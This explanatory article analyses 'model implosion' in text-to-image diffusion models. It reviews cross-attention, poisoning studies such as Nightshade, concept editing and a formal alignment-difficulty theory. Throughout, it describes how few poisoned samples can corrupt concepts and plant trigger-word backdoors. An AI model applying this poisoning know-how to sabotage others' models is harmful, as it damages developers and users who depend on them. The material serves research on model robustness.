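# Implosion in text-to-image diffusion models when many concepts are changed at once

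## How a diffusion model connects words to images, and how its concepts are changed

Text-to-image diffusion models turn a written prompt into a picture. A concept is a word for an object, person or style that a prompt can ask for, such as "bird". Developers, users and attackers change the concepts in these models for reasons such as removing an artist's style, adding a pet or sabotaging a model that trains on scraped art. One such change usually leaves the rest of the model working. After hundreds of changes, a model can lose the ability to produce coherent images for prompts in general, including prompts for concepts that nobody tried to change. This failure is called model implosion.

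*Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) formally analyzes this failure when it is caused by poisoned training data. Other researchers have since reported damage from other kinds of change. The possible explanations are contradictory pairings of text and image, edits that interfere with each other in shared weights, collisions between separately added concepts, and slow drift from the original weights. Choosing between them requires some understanding of how these models use words.

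### From prompt to picture

Most of the models in question are latent diffusion models, introduced by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An image encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns the latent back into a picture. With a downsampling factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. This compression saves computation, since training a strong diffusion model directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days.

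A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, called its embedding. Most research on implosion uses Stable Diffusion, a family of open models whose text encoder is the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

Between the two encoders sits the denoising network, a U-Net. During training, the software adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of a training image, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the encoded caption $\tau(y)$. Training minimises the average of

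$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2.$$

To generate an image, the software runs this process in reverse. It starts from pure noise, removes some of the predicted noise at each of perhaps 50 steps, and decodes the result. The training objective doesn't require captions to be true. The model uses them only to help predict noise, so if enough captions containing "dog" accompany pictures of cats, it learns to produce a cat when prompted with "dog".

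Ding and colleagues note that trainers normally leave the image and text encoders unchanged when they update a model, so new training data changes the denoising network. Some methods of adding concepts also retrain the text encoder, so damage can start there too.

### The layers that every word shares

Text enters the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. Each layer computes three matrices. The queries $Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t)$ come from the image features $\varphi(z_t)$, with one row per image position. The keys $K = W_K\,\tau(y)$ and the values $V = W_V\,\tau(y)$ come from the text, with one row per token. The output of the layer is

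$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^T$ scores every image position against every token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax then turns the scores at each position into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer returns the weighted average of the values. Roughly, a word's key determines where the word affects the image, and its value determines what it contributes there.

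A cross-attention map displays the weights for one token as a greyscale picture. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted these maps for a prompt with a bear and a bird, and found that the bear's pixels had high weights for the word "bear". The layout was already visible in the early denoising steps. They also showed that the maps influence the image's structure. When they copied the maps from a "lemon cake" image into the generation of other cakes, the new images kept the original composition. When they reused only the random seed, the structure changed completely. The maps are useful for diagnosis because they have this causal role. In an undamaged model, the map for "bird" shows the outline of a bird, but Ding and colleagues found scattered noise in the map from an imploded model.

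No part of the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ is reserved for birds. Every token of every prompt passes through the same matrices at every denoising step. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and their key and value matrices make up only 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters, according to Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

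A little algebra shows the consequence. Suppose someone adds a correction $\Delta W$ to $W_K$ in order to move the key of a word with embedding $c_1$ by an amount $\delta$. The smallest correction that does this is $\Delta W = \delta c_1^T / \|c_1\|^2$. The key of any other word, with embedding $c_2$, then moves by

$$\Delta W c_2 = \delta\,\frac{c_1^T c_2}{\|c_1\|^2}.$$

This is zero only if the two embeddings are at right angles. If they have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.3, the second word's key unintentionally moves 30% as far as the first's. Damage can also spread within a prompt because the attention weights at each position sum to one, so a word whose key now scores higher leaves less weight for the others.

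Orgad and colleagues saw this kind of spillover. When they edited a model to show more women for the prompt "software developer", prompts for a CEO also produced more women. Professions with the same stereotypical gender affected one another most.

Changing a model's keys may disrupt it more easily than changing its values. *ConceptSplit* (2025) bases its method for teaching a model several personal concepts on an experiment that compares training the key matrices, the value matrices, or both. It tracks the entropy of the attention maps, a measure of how widely attention spreads. Training the keys, alone or with the values, made the maps noisy, and their entropy stayed roughly level instead of falling. The experiment involved personalisation from a few images rather than the hundreds of changes that precede implosion, but imploded models also produce noisy maps.

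Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, trained all the weights of the denoising network on a new concept. The cross-attention weights were only 5% of the parameters, but they changed much more than the others relative to their starting size. This is another reason to suspect cross-attention, though it is only suggestive, because a layer can change a great deal without causing the harm, and a small change elsewhere might matter more.

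The issue remains in newer models. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a Stable Diffusion model whose U-Net is three times larger than in earlier versions, mainly because of additional attention blocks and a second text encoder. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a paper on removing concepts, still calls cross-attention a fundamental building block of many leading text-to-image diffusion models.

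### How people change many concepts

An attacker can poison a diffusion model through its training data, without access to the model itself. The attacker publishes images that have the features of one concept but captions that mention another, and waits for a model's developer to collect them. In the standard example, from *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), pictures of cats have captions about dogs, and the trained model generates a cat when prompted for a dog. This is a dirty-label poison, because the mismatch between image and caption is visible. A clean-label poison looks right to a person because the picture does show a dog, but the attacker has altered its pixels slightly so that the image encoder's output is close to its output for a cat.

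Closed-form edits need no training images. The editor specifies the keys and values that certain words should produce, then solves an equation for new key and value matrices. To make roses blue, Orgad and colleagues solved for matrices that gave "a pack of roses" nearly the same keys and values as "a pack of blue roses", with a penalty for moving far from the old weights. The edit took about 0.4 seconds and also turned "a field of roses" blue. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) extends the approach to many concepts at once and takes a list of concepts to preserve. The same method can erase an unwanted concept by mapping it to a harmless substitute, so that the model no longer draws it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists one method, EMCID, that scales to over 1,000 simultaneous modifications.

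Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small set of new pairs. Fine-tuning that adds a new association between words and images is called concept injection. Kumari and colleagues taught Stable Diffusion the word "moongate", a circular garden gate. Without safeguards, the prompt "photo of a moon" then also produced pictures resembling moongates. They largely prevented this by mixing in 200 real images with similar captions. Attackers can also use injection to create backdoors, which are associations that a secret trigger word activates. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors such as one where "a photo of sunglass" gives sunglasses, but the same prompt with the trigger gives a sandwich.

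An adapter leaves the original weights frozen and stores a small correction beside them. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind, the correction to each matrix is the product of two thin matrices, so the file is small and easy to share. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes an erasure method called MACE, which trains one LoRA adapter for each concept to be removed and then fuses up to 100 of them into a single model. The corrections for different concepts are separate while the adapters are in separate files, but merging them puts the corrections into the same matrices.

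### What the measurements can miss

A CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt. CLIP encodes both as vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between them. The usable range is narrow. Shan and colleagues report an average of 0.33 for an undamaged SDXL and 0.20 for a model that outputs random noise. CLIP scores have no natural cutoff for a "correct" image, so Ding and colleagues used 0.236, the value that 90% of images from an undamaged Stable Diffusion 1.5 exceed. They still found images above this cutoff, scoring 0.249 and 0.261, that either showed the wrong thing or carried no information.

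The aesthetic score comes from a predictor of visual appeal that uses CLIP's image features, and Ding and colleagues set the passing score at 6.5. The predictor doesn't use the prompt, so an attractive picture of the wrong object still scores well. When they poisoned a single concept, only 11.6% of the images for that concept passed the CLIP test, while 92% passed the aesthetic one. Aesthetic scores are also hard to compare between papers. Wang and colleagues report an average of 5.1 for a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5, but when Ding and colleagues lightly poisoned single concepts in the same model, about 89% of its images of untouched concepts scored above 6.5. The two groups are probably using different scorers or scales, so only comparisons within one paper are reliable.

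Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares collections of images. A pretrained classifier turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures how much the means and covariances of those features differ between the generated and real images. Lower scores are better. Shan and colleagues report 15.0 for undamaged SDXL and 49.4 for noise. Unlike the two per-image scores, FID can detect a loss of variety. But it doesn't take the prompt into account, and Ding and colleagues chose not to use it, citing evidence that it measures visual quality poorly. Averages can also hide damage, as results for the blue-roses method show. After a single edit, the share of correct images for neighbouring concepts that should have stayed the same fell from 90% to 68%. Over the same edits, FID improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10, and the CLIP score (here multiplied by 100) fell only from 31.24 to 30.88.

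Clean accuracy is the share of images from ordinary prompts that match the prompt. What counts as a match depends on the test, and Wang and colleagues use two. Their automatic test counts an image as correct if its CLIP score exceeds the 25th percentile of scores from clean generations. A clean model should pass about 75% of the time on the images that set the cutoff, yet theirs scores 95.9%, so the calibration images and the test images must differ somehow. In their human test, one annotator judges each of 100 images per model. With so few images, a gap of ten percentage points between two mediocre models could be chance, although averaging over several runs, as they did, reduces the risk. In a backdoor study, an ordinary prompt is one without a trigger. It may still name a concept that an attacker targeted, so clean accuracy is not always accuracy on untouched concepts.

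Ding and colleagues combine CLIP and aesthetic scores to cover the gaps between them. Their measure, model utility, is the percentage of images with a CLIP score above 0.236 and an aesthetic score above 6.5. After they poisoned 100 concepts in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 85% of its images still passed the CLIP test, but many were single blocks of colour, and utility was 18%. Utility does not distinguish between kinds of failure. A fall could mean ugly images of the right object or attractive images of the wrong one, and only the second resembles ordinary mislabelling. The test prompts are also just "a photo of" plus a concept, so utility does not measure whether a model can still combine several objects in a scene.

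### Where the word "implosion" comes from

Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago wrote in 2023 that many simultaneous poisoning attacks could "destabilize" a model. A year later, Ding and colleagues from the same laboratory called this "model implosion" and distinguished it from ordinary successful poisoning. A lightly poisoned model has learned a wrong association, so its attention map for "bird", for example, clearly shows a chandelier. In an imploded model, the map usually shows no identifiable object, even for concepts that nobody poisoned.

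The term "implosion" had a limited scope at that point. Ding and colleagues mention the editing and erasing of concepts, but write that this setting "differs from the one in our work". Wang and colleagues later applied the term to large-scale concept injection, which stretches it moderately. Their attackers fine-tune the weights directly, one after another, and want ordinary prompts to keep working, but they still train on text paired with images that do not match it. Applying the term to closed-form edits stretches it further, because these edits use no text-image pairs that could contradict each other. If a model edited this way also loses untouched concepts and produces incoherent images with scattered attention maps, then contradictory data cannot fully explain implosion. If it only draws the wrong things, calling the result implosion would be misleading.

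Implosion is different from "model collapse", the decline of a model whose training data comes increasingly from its own output. *Model Collapse* (Boutet de Monvel, 2026) discusses an artwork in which six rounds of such training turned Stable Diffusion's picture of a chair into abstract noise. Collapse develops over repeated rounds of training and doesn't require mismatched captions, whereas poisoned data can implode a model in a single round.

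## What happens when training data for many concepts is corrupted

Nightshade, a free tool that Shan and colleagues built for artists, gave the first sign that poisoned data could ruin a whole model. It subtly alters images so that they damage models trained on them, to discourage AI companies from scraping art without permission. A single Nightshade attack corrupts one concept, but Shan and colleagues found wider damage when they combined hundreds of attacks.

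### Why a few hundred images can corrupt a concept

An attacker who wants to corrupt "dragon" in an image generator only has to compete with the training images whose captions mention dragons or something similar. These are a small share of the hundreds of millions of images the generator trains on. Shan and colleagues counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a popular dataset of about 600 million image-text pairs. "Dragon" appeared in 0.049% of captions and "alien" in 0.0087%. More than 92% of nouns each appeared in less than 0.04%, or 240,000 pairs. By comparison, attacks on image classifiers usually have to corrupt 5% to 20% of the training data, and even 1% of a large generator's data would be millions of images.

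They then tested plainly mislabelled pictures. They trained a latent diffusion model from scratch on 1 million image-text pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean samples related to each target concept. Adding 500 mismatched pairs for a concept made 77% of the model's images of it wrong, according to a CLIP-based classifier. Larger pretrained models had seen an average of 986,000 samples per concept, over 400 times as many, but 750 mismatched pairs in a later round of training still made about 85% of images of the concept wrong. Earlier exposure to clean data gave little protection, probably because further training shifts the weights towards the data in the current round.

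Nightshade, a clean-label poison, needs only about 100 samples to corrupt a concept. These samples all push the model in the same direction, whereas ordinary training images vary so much that their effects partly cancel.

When the model had trained on a small number of poisoned samples, some images still showed the right concept but with errors, such as a dog with six legs. Participants in a user study rated only 40% of these nominally correct images as usable when the model had trained on 25 poisoned samples, and 20% when it had trained on 50. So incoherent images can appear even when only one concept is attacked, if the poison is strong enough to disturb the old association but too weak to replace it.

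### How the damage spreads to related words

Poisoning "dog" also affects related words such as "puppy" and "husky", an effect Shan and colleagues call bleed-through. They measured how it varies in SDXL with the distance between words' CLIP text embeddings, where a distance below 4.8 typically indicates near-synonyms. With 100 poison samples, 85% of images for the poisoned concept were wrong. The error rate was 76% for words within a distance of 3, 69% between 3 and 6, 22% between 6 and 9, and 5% beyond that, which is no worse than a clean model. Tripling the number of poison samples raised the error rate between 6 and 9 to 55% but hardly changed it for more distant words.

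Poisoning a concept can also damage related prompts that are far from it in the embedding space. For example, a model with a poisoned "fantasy art" concept failed on "a painting by Michael Whelan", a fantasy artist. Across 28 art styles, poisoning a style with 200 samples made at least 91% of images wrong when the prompt named only an artist who worked in that style.

A single attack leaves most of the vocabulary unaffected. Of the roughly 2,000 words that Shan and colleagues tested, an average of 70, or 3.5%, were within a distance of 9 of the poisoned word. But with many attacks, these neighbourhoods overlap. If poisoned words were spread evenly through the vocabulary, 250 attacks would give the average word about nine poisoned neighbours within that distance, and 500 would give it about 17. Bleed-through could therefore reach almost every word. This is a rough estimate, and it doesn't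 show that the effects of several poisoned neighbours add up.

### What hundreds of attacks did to SDXL

Two poisoning attacks can work on the same model without interfering with each other. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" towards cats and "fantasy art" towards impressionism, a prompt with both terms produced a cat in an impressionist style. They suspected that poisoning more concepts would cause broader harm, because a model also learns coarse features that many concepts share, such as the general shape of an animal.

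Researchers poisoned SDXL's training data for randomly chosen nouns, using 100 samples per noun, then generated images for 20,000 captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

| Poisoned concepts | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 0.20 | 49.4 |

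With 250 poisoned concepts, both measures had moved about 70% of the way from the clean model's scores to those of random noise. Shan and colleagues write that such a model can no longer generate meaningful images. This slightly overstates the damage at 250 concepts, which they also describe as the point where quality starts to degrade noticeably. They report images resembling random noise at 500 to 1,000 concepts.

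These averages don't measure untouched concepts alone, because some COCO captions may mention poisoned nouns. The evidence on untouched concepts is a small set of sample images for "a person", "a painting" and "seashell", which got worse as the averages did. Shan and colleagues suggested that mismatched pairs make text and images harder to align, which corrupts the cross-attention layers, but they left the cause to later work.

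### Measuring the harm to untouched concepts

Ding and colleagues scored poisoned and untouched concepts separately. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, including 40 poisoned samples for each of 100, 250 or 500 concepts. They picked these concepts at random from 500 of the most frequent nouns in LAION-Aesthetic captions and gave each a random target.

Each model generated five images for each of 1,000 test concepts. Half of the concepts came from the pool of 500 nouns, and half were other common nouns, 78.4% of which had no synonym in the pool. Accuracy is the share of images that pass the CLIP test, and utility is the share that pass it and also have a passing aesthetic score.

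| Poison | Poisoned concepts | Poison share | Accuracy, untouched | Accuracy, poisoned | Utility, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.90 | – | 0.884 |
| Dirty-label | 100 | 8% | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.576 |
| Dirty-label | 250 | 20% | 0.435 | 0.427 | 0.416 |
| Dirty-label | 500 | 40% | 0.34 | 0.374 | 0.356 |
| Clean-label | 100 | 8% | 0.717 | 0.81 | 0.663 |
| Clean-label | 250 | 20% | 0.625 | 0.604 | 0.552 |
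| Clean-label | 500 | 40% | 0.548 | 0.584 | 0.473 |

The unpoisoned model was also fine-tuned, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the losses. Another group, Wang and colleagues, later saw a similar decline when they applied Nightshade to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a somewhat different setup. Clean accuracy fell from 80.8% with 50 poisoned concepts to 56.7% with 500.

The poisoned concepts did about as well as the untouched ones, and sometimes better. With 100 clean-label concepts, the poisoned ones scored 0.81 and the untouched ones 0.717. Bleed-through alone can't easily explain this. A single Nightshade attack damages its target most and more distant concepts less, so if bleed-through were the only cause of damage to the untouched concepts, the poisoned ones should have done clearly worse. Forty samples per concept seem to have been too few to reliably replace what the model had learned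 about each one, but together they damaged the model as a whole.

In the one-concept control, by contrast, poisoning corrupted the targeted concept but left the others mostly working. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five models, each with a different poisoned concept and a poison share of 1%, which gave that concept several times as many poisoned samples as each poisoned concept had in the main runs. Accuracy was 0.116 on the poisoned concept and stayed at 0.832 on untouched ones.

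The untouched concepts still scored below the unpoisoned model's 0.90. The drop is larger than the variation between the five models, whose standard deviation was 0.018, so poisoning one concept may have slightly harmed the model in general. However, the control used only 500 test concepts, and if they were harder than the full 1,000, that would explain some of the drop.

With 500 dirty-label concepts, 76.6% of images passed the aesthetic test, but only 35.6% also matched their prompts. So about 41% looked good enough but didn't match their prompts, and another 23% failed both tests. A passing aesthetic score doesn't guarantee a coherent picture, but these results suggest that Stable Diffusion 1.5 often produced presentable images that had little to do with the prompt. This would be expected if the prompt had largely stopped affecting the image.

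Poisoning less common words also harms the model. Ding and colleagues repeated the dirty-label run with the nouns ranked 1,501st to 2,000th in frequency. Utility on a separate set of 500 untouched concepts was 0.392, compared with 0.375 when they poisoned the 500 most frequent nouns.

### What the attention maps looked like

Ding and colleagues also tracked the cross-attention maps of two unpoisoned concepts, "seashell" and "balloon", as they poisoned more concepts. Both words were farther than the synonym distance of 4.8 from every poisoned concept. As the number of poisoned concepts rose from 100 to 500, the maps gradually lost their outlines and became scattered noise, and the images became incoherent. When only "fish" was poisoned, the map for "bird" still showed a bird.

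For the two-object prompt "a photo of dog wearing hat", the imploded model's attention maps for "dog" and "hat" were both noisy and looked very much alike. Ding and colleagues concluded that the cross-attention layers could no longer distinguish the two words. In the attention formula, this would mean that the keys for "dog" and "hat" get similar scores at each position, so neither word has its own region of the image.

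This fits the idea that implosion breaks the link between words and image regions, but we can't tell from the maps which failure came first. The queries come from the image features, so if something else in the network had already made the developing image incoherent, there would be no dog for the word "dog" to match, and the map would be noisy even with undamaged keys. Ding and colleagues also inspected the maps only by eye and didn't score the noise or the similarity between maps.

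### More concepts, or just more poison?

Ding and colleagues attribute implosion to the number of poisoned concepts. In their main experiment, though, each additional concept brought another 40 poisoned samples while the size of the dataset stayed the same. With $C$ poisoned concepts, the poison share was

$$\rho = \frac{40\,C}{50{,}000} = 0.0008\,C.$$

The share of training data that was corrupted rose from 8% to 20% to 40% as the number of corrupted concepts rose from 100 to 250 to 500, so the experiment can't separate the effect of corrupting more concepts from that of corrupting more data.

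The one-concept control doesn't show whether the damage depends on the number of poisoned concepts or on the share of poisoned data, because it had fewer concepts and a much smaller share. Accuracy on untouched concepts was 0.90 with no poison, 0.832 at a 1% share, and 0.656, 0.435 and 0.34 at the three dirty-label shares. All five numbers could fit a smooth curve against share, so share alone could explain the decline.

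The kind of mismatch evidently matters as well as the share of corrupted data, because clean-label and dirty-label runs with the same number of concepts and the same share had quite different results. With 500 concepts, for example, the results were 0.548 and 0.34 respectively. In a small test on CIFAR10, an image dataset with only ten classes, Ding and colleagues mislabelled about a third of the data across eight classes, and accuracy on the two untouched classes was still 0.874.

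Shan and colleagues' model trained from scratch had a CLIP score of 0.24 after they poisoned 500 concepts, the same score as SDXL with 250 poisoned concepts. Poisoned samples made up just under 5% of the data for the model trained from scratch (50,000 added to 1 million clean samples). For SDXL, they made up either 20% or 33%, depending on which of the paper's two figures for clean pairs is correct, 100,000 or 50,000. Similar damage at such different shares might mean that the number of concepts matters, but the models and training methods also differed.

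The closest thing to a test with very many concepts comes from research on accidental labelling errors. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024), Chen, Han and colleagues trained models from scratch on data to which they had deliberately added errors. They changed a fraction of the labels in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, to random other classes, and swapped captions between images in CC3M, a captioned dataset. Error rates ranged from 0% to 20%, and the errors could affect any concept in the data.

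Corruption rates of up to 7.5% improved the images. FID fell, CLIP scores rose for the captioned models, and the images became more varied. At higher rates, most measures began to worsen, though some remained better than with clean data. Chen and colleagues describe a decline in quality and diversity, not a general loss of coherent images. Yet in Ding and colleagues' experiment, an 8% share of corrupted data spread over only 100 concepts reduced accuracy on untouched concepts by 24 percentage points.

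So corrupting many concepts doesn't always cause implosion, even when a substantial share of the data is wrong. One likely reason is that random errors are scattered. If 10% of the pictures labelled "collie" show other things, those pictures are spread over hundreds of classes, while the other 90% still show collies. In contrast, Ding and colleagues' poisoned samples for a concept all had the same wrong target. They may also have outnumbered the clean samples for some words. At the frequency Shan and colleagues measured, a random sample of 50,000 pairs would contain only about 25 that mention dragons.

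The run with less common words is some evidence against the second part of this explanation. Rarer words have fewer clean samples to offset the same 40 poisoned ones, but the damage was about the same. Poisoning may also do less damage when a model is trained from scratch than when it is fine-tuned, because the model trains on far more data and has no earlier associations to disrupt.

A direct test would keep the number of poisoned samples fixed and vary the number of concepts they target. For example, researchers could put 4,000 poisoned samples in a set of 50,000 pairs and divide them among 10, 100 or 500 concepts. If untouched concepts degraded equally each time, the total amount of poison would be the better explanation. If they degraded much more when the poison covered 500 concepts, with only eight samples each, the number of concepts would matter independently of the total. Neither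 Shan and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues report such a test.

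## Alignment difficulty: the first formal explanation

These experiments don't separate the number of poisoned concepts from the amount of poison, but a theory of implosion might give a reason to expect one to matter more. In the first formal theory, Ding and colleagues argue that poisoning many concepts makes the pairing of words with images too hard for a model to learn. They estimate this difficulty with a number called alignment difficulty (AD), which they compute from the training data alone.

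### Text and images as two graphs

Cross-attention is difficult to analyse directly because it runs in many layers, each tied to the denoising process. Ding and colleagues replace it with the simpler problem of finding a mapping between two graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. In the text graph, each point is a text embedding, and the weight of a link is the similarity between two texts. In the image graph, each point is an image embedding, and the weights are visual similarities. The mapping should take each text point to a matching image point, so that "bird" leads to a picture of a bird.

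Each captioned image in the training data ties one text point to one image point, and the learner has to work out the rest of the mapping from these pairs. The learner also starts with a rough measure of how well any text fits any image. If this measure were perfect, the learner wouldn't need training data, because it could choose the best-fitting image for each text. It can also use the fact that similar texts usually go with similar images. Since "puppy" is close to "dog" in the text graph, pictures of puppies should be close to pictures of dogs in the image graph.

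For simplicity, the theory assumes that each text point has exactly one matching image point. A real diffusion model can draw many different birds for the same prompt, and this difference matters when the theory is used to explain incoherent images.

### The formula

Suppose the training set $T$ has $N$ samples, each with an image embedding $x_i$ and a text embedding $y_i$. Its alignment difficulty is

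$$AD(T) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i} D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i, y_i) + \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\left|D_{\text{img}}(x_i, x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y_i, y_k)\right|.$$

The first sum, the feature term, averages the distance between each image and its own caption. A picture of a chandelier is far from a caption about a bird, so mislabelled samples raise this term.

The second sum, the structure term, compares every pair of samples to measure whether their images are as far apart as their captions. If two pictures both show cats but one is captioned "cat" and the other "dog", the images are close together while the captions are far apart, and the mismatch raises AD. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the feature term.

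The formula adapts the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares two graphs by searching for the best matching between their points. AD doesn't need this search because the captions already determine which text goes with which image.

In their main experiments, Ding and colleagues take both kinds of embedding from CLIP, use cosine distances scaled between 0 and 1, and set $\alpha$ to 0.8. They chose this value because it had worked best in earlier research on graph matching. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, AD still increased with the number of poisoned concepts.

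Because AD is computed with CLIP, a dataset has the same AD whichever diffusion model trains on it. This is convenient, but AD probably understates the effect of clean-label poison. CLIP's embedding of an altered dog picture is still fairly close to that of its caption, even though the diffusion model's own image encoder gives the picture a latent much like a cat's.

AD is also an average, so duplicating every sample in a dataset would not change it. It reflects the mix of good and bad samples, but not how much data a model sees or how long it trains.

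### Adjusting the formula for fine-tuning

The formula applies directly to a model trained from scratch, but computing AD over the original and new data combined does not work well for a fine-tuned model. Stable Diffusion's base models were trained on more than 170 million samples, so adding 50,000 would hardly change AD, even though fine-tuning on those 50,000 can ruin the model.

Ding and colleagues instead estimate the difficulty as a weighted sum,

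$$(1-\lambda)\,AD(T_0) + \lambda\,AD(T),$$

where $T_0$ is the original training data, $T$ is the fine-tuning data, and $1-\lambda$ represents how much the model retains from its earlier training. They don't need a value for $\lambda$ to compare poisoned datasets. For a given base model, $AD(T_0)$ is constant, so they simply compare the values of $AD(T)$.

This works only if the training method is also constant. A higher learning rate or a longer run would presumably give the new data more weight, which means a larger $\lambda$. Two runs on identical data could then do very different amounts of damage, even though $AD(T)$ is the same for both.

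### Why one poisoned concept barely changes AD

Suppose an attacker poisons "bird" towards "chandelier". Let $\rho$ be the poison share, $n_p$ the number of training samples that mention birds and $n_t$ the number that mention chandeliers. Ding and colleagues estimate that AD rises by at most

$$\alpha\rho\,\Delta_{\text{feature}} + 2(1-\alpha)\,\rho\left(\frac{n_p+n_t}{N}-\rho\right)\Delta_{\text{structure}}.$$

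The two $\Delta$ terms are the largest increases in distance and in structural mismatch that a poisoned sample can cause, and neither can exceed 1. If birds and chandeliers each make up 2% of the data and the poison share is 1%, the feature part is at most 0.008 and the structure part at most 0.00012. In a test with a 1% poison share, AD rose only from 0.441 to 0.444.

An attack can succeed with only a small change in AD, because the poisoned data is then about as easy to learn as clean data. The model should learn it about as well, including the false link between "bird" and chandeliers, and should still generate other concepts correctly. Ding and colleagues present this as a conjecture, and it broadly fits their one-concept control.

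When only one concept is poisoned, alignment difficulty (AD) stays low because the share of poisoned data is small. Having only one concept barely affects the calculation.

### Proving that AD rises with more poisoned concepts

The central theorem concerns a simplified dataset of $N$ samples, with $n$ samples for each concept. The attacker chooses $C$ concepts and replaces $m < n$ of the samples for each one. Each replacement pairs a caption about the poisoned concept with an image of another concept, which is the poisoned concept's target. No two poisoned concepts have the same target.

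All distances are either 0 or 1. The distance between an image and its caption is 0 for a clean sample and 1 for a poisoned one. The distance between two images, or between two captions, is 0 if they have the same concept and 1 otherwise. Concepts are therefore perfectly separated, and "puppy" is as far from "dog" as it is from "bridge".

With these distances, a clean dataset has an AD of 0. In the proof, the mismatch from each poisoned sample adds $\alpha/N$ to the feature term, for a total of $\alpha mC/N$.

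For the structure term, consider a chandelier picture with a caption about birds. It conflicts with each of the $n-m$ clean bird samples, because the captions match but the images don't. It also conflicts with every clean chandelier sample, because the images match but the captions don't. There are at least $n-m$ of these, and $n$ if nobody has poisoned "chandelier". So each poisoned sample has at least $2(n-m)$ conflicts, and the formula counts each conflict twice, once from either side. Ding and colleagues add these contributions to get the lower bound

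$$AD \geq \frac{\alpha mC}{N} + \frac{4(1-\alpha)\,m(n-m)\,C}{N^2}.$$

Both parts grow with $C$. A rising lower bound doesn't strictly prove that AD itself rises, but AD does rise with $\alpha$ at 0.8. Poisoning another concept can remove a few existing conflicts if that concept was already a target, but the increase in the feature term always outweighs this reduction.

The abstract states that alignment difficulty increases with the number of poisoned concepts, but the theorem states only that this is true for at least one arrangement of poisoned data, provided that the concepts are well separated.

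### A worked example

An example dataset has 50,000 samples, with 100 for each of 500 concepts. The attacker replaces 40 samples for each poisoned concept, and $\alpha$ is 0.8.

| Poisoned concepts | Poison share | Feature part | Structure part | Lower bound on AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 0.0640 | 0.00008 | 0.0641 |
| 250 | 20% | 0.1600 | 0.00019 | 0.1602 |
| 500 | 40% | 0.3200 | 0.00038 | 0.3204 |

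The bound is almost exactly $\alpha$ times the poison share. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, the structure part equals the feature part multiplied by $(n-m)/N$, which is 0.12% here. It is small because most comparisons in a large dataset are between samples of unrelated concepts, and poisoning doesn't change those comparisons.

The calculation also shows that spreading a fixed number of poisoned samples over more concepts barely raises the theory's bound. With 4,000 samples, the bound is 0.06403 if the attacker covers 50 concepts with 80 samples each, and 0.06412 if the attacker covers 400 concepts with 10 samples each. That is an increase of only 0.14% for eight times as many concepts.

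So the theorem gives almost no reason to think that the number of concepts matters beyond its effect on the poison share. If an experiment showed that the same amount of poison did much more damage when spread over more concepts, AD would be missing the main cause of implosion.

The assumption that every poisoned concept has a different target also keeps the structure part small. If 499 concepts all had the remaining one (say, cats) as their target, their poisoned images would all match while their captions differed. These conflicts grow roughly with the square of the number of concepts, and they would add about 0.032 to AD, a tenth of the feature part. Even then, AD might not measure difficulty, since learning to draw a cat for every prompt seems easier than learning 499 different wrong associations.

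### Wrong captions and contradictory captions

The feature term measures how wrong the captions are, not how much they contradict each other. If someone consistently swaps all the concept labels in pairs throughout the simplified dataset, every dog picture has a caption about cats and every cat picture has one about dogs. Every sample is then mislabelled, so the feature term contributes 0.8, two and a half times as much as in the last row of the table. The structure term is zero because images of the same concept still have matching captions.

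A model trained from scratch should learn this dataset about as easily as the original, because it has not yet learned which pictures go with "dog", and each word still goes with one kind of picture. A fine-tuned model would have more to relearn, but there is no obvious reason it would produce incoherent images.

The structure term is a better measure of contradiction. Its value, $m(n-m)$, is zero when all the samples for a concept are clean or all are wrong, and largest when half are wrong. But in a dataset with hundreds of concepts, this term has almost no influence on AD. AD mostly tracks the amount of mislabelled data, so if contradiction causes implosion, AD mostly measures something that accompanies the cause in these experiments.

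The theorem also doesn't explain harm to untouched concepts. In the simplified dataset, a concept that is neither poisoned nor a target adds nothing to AD. For example, a seashell picture matches its caption and conflicts with no other sample. AD is a single number for the whole dataset, so linking a high AD to bad pictures of seashells requires a further argument.

### The averaging conjecture

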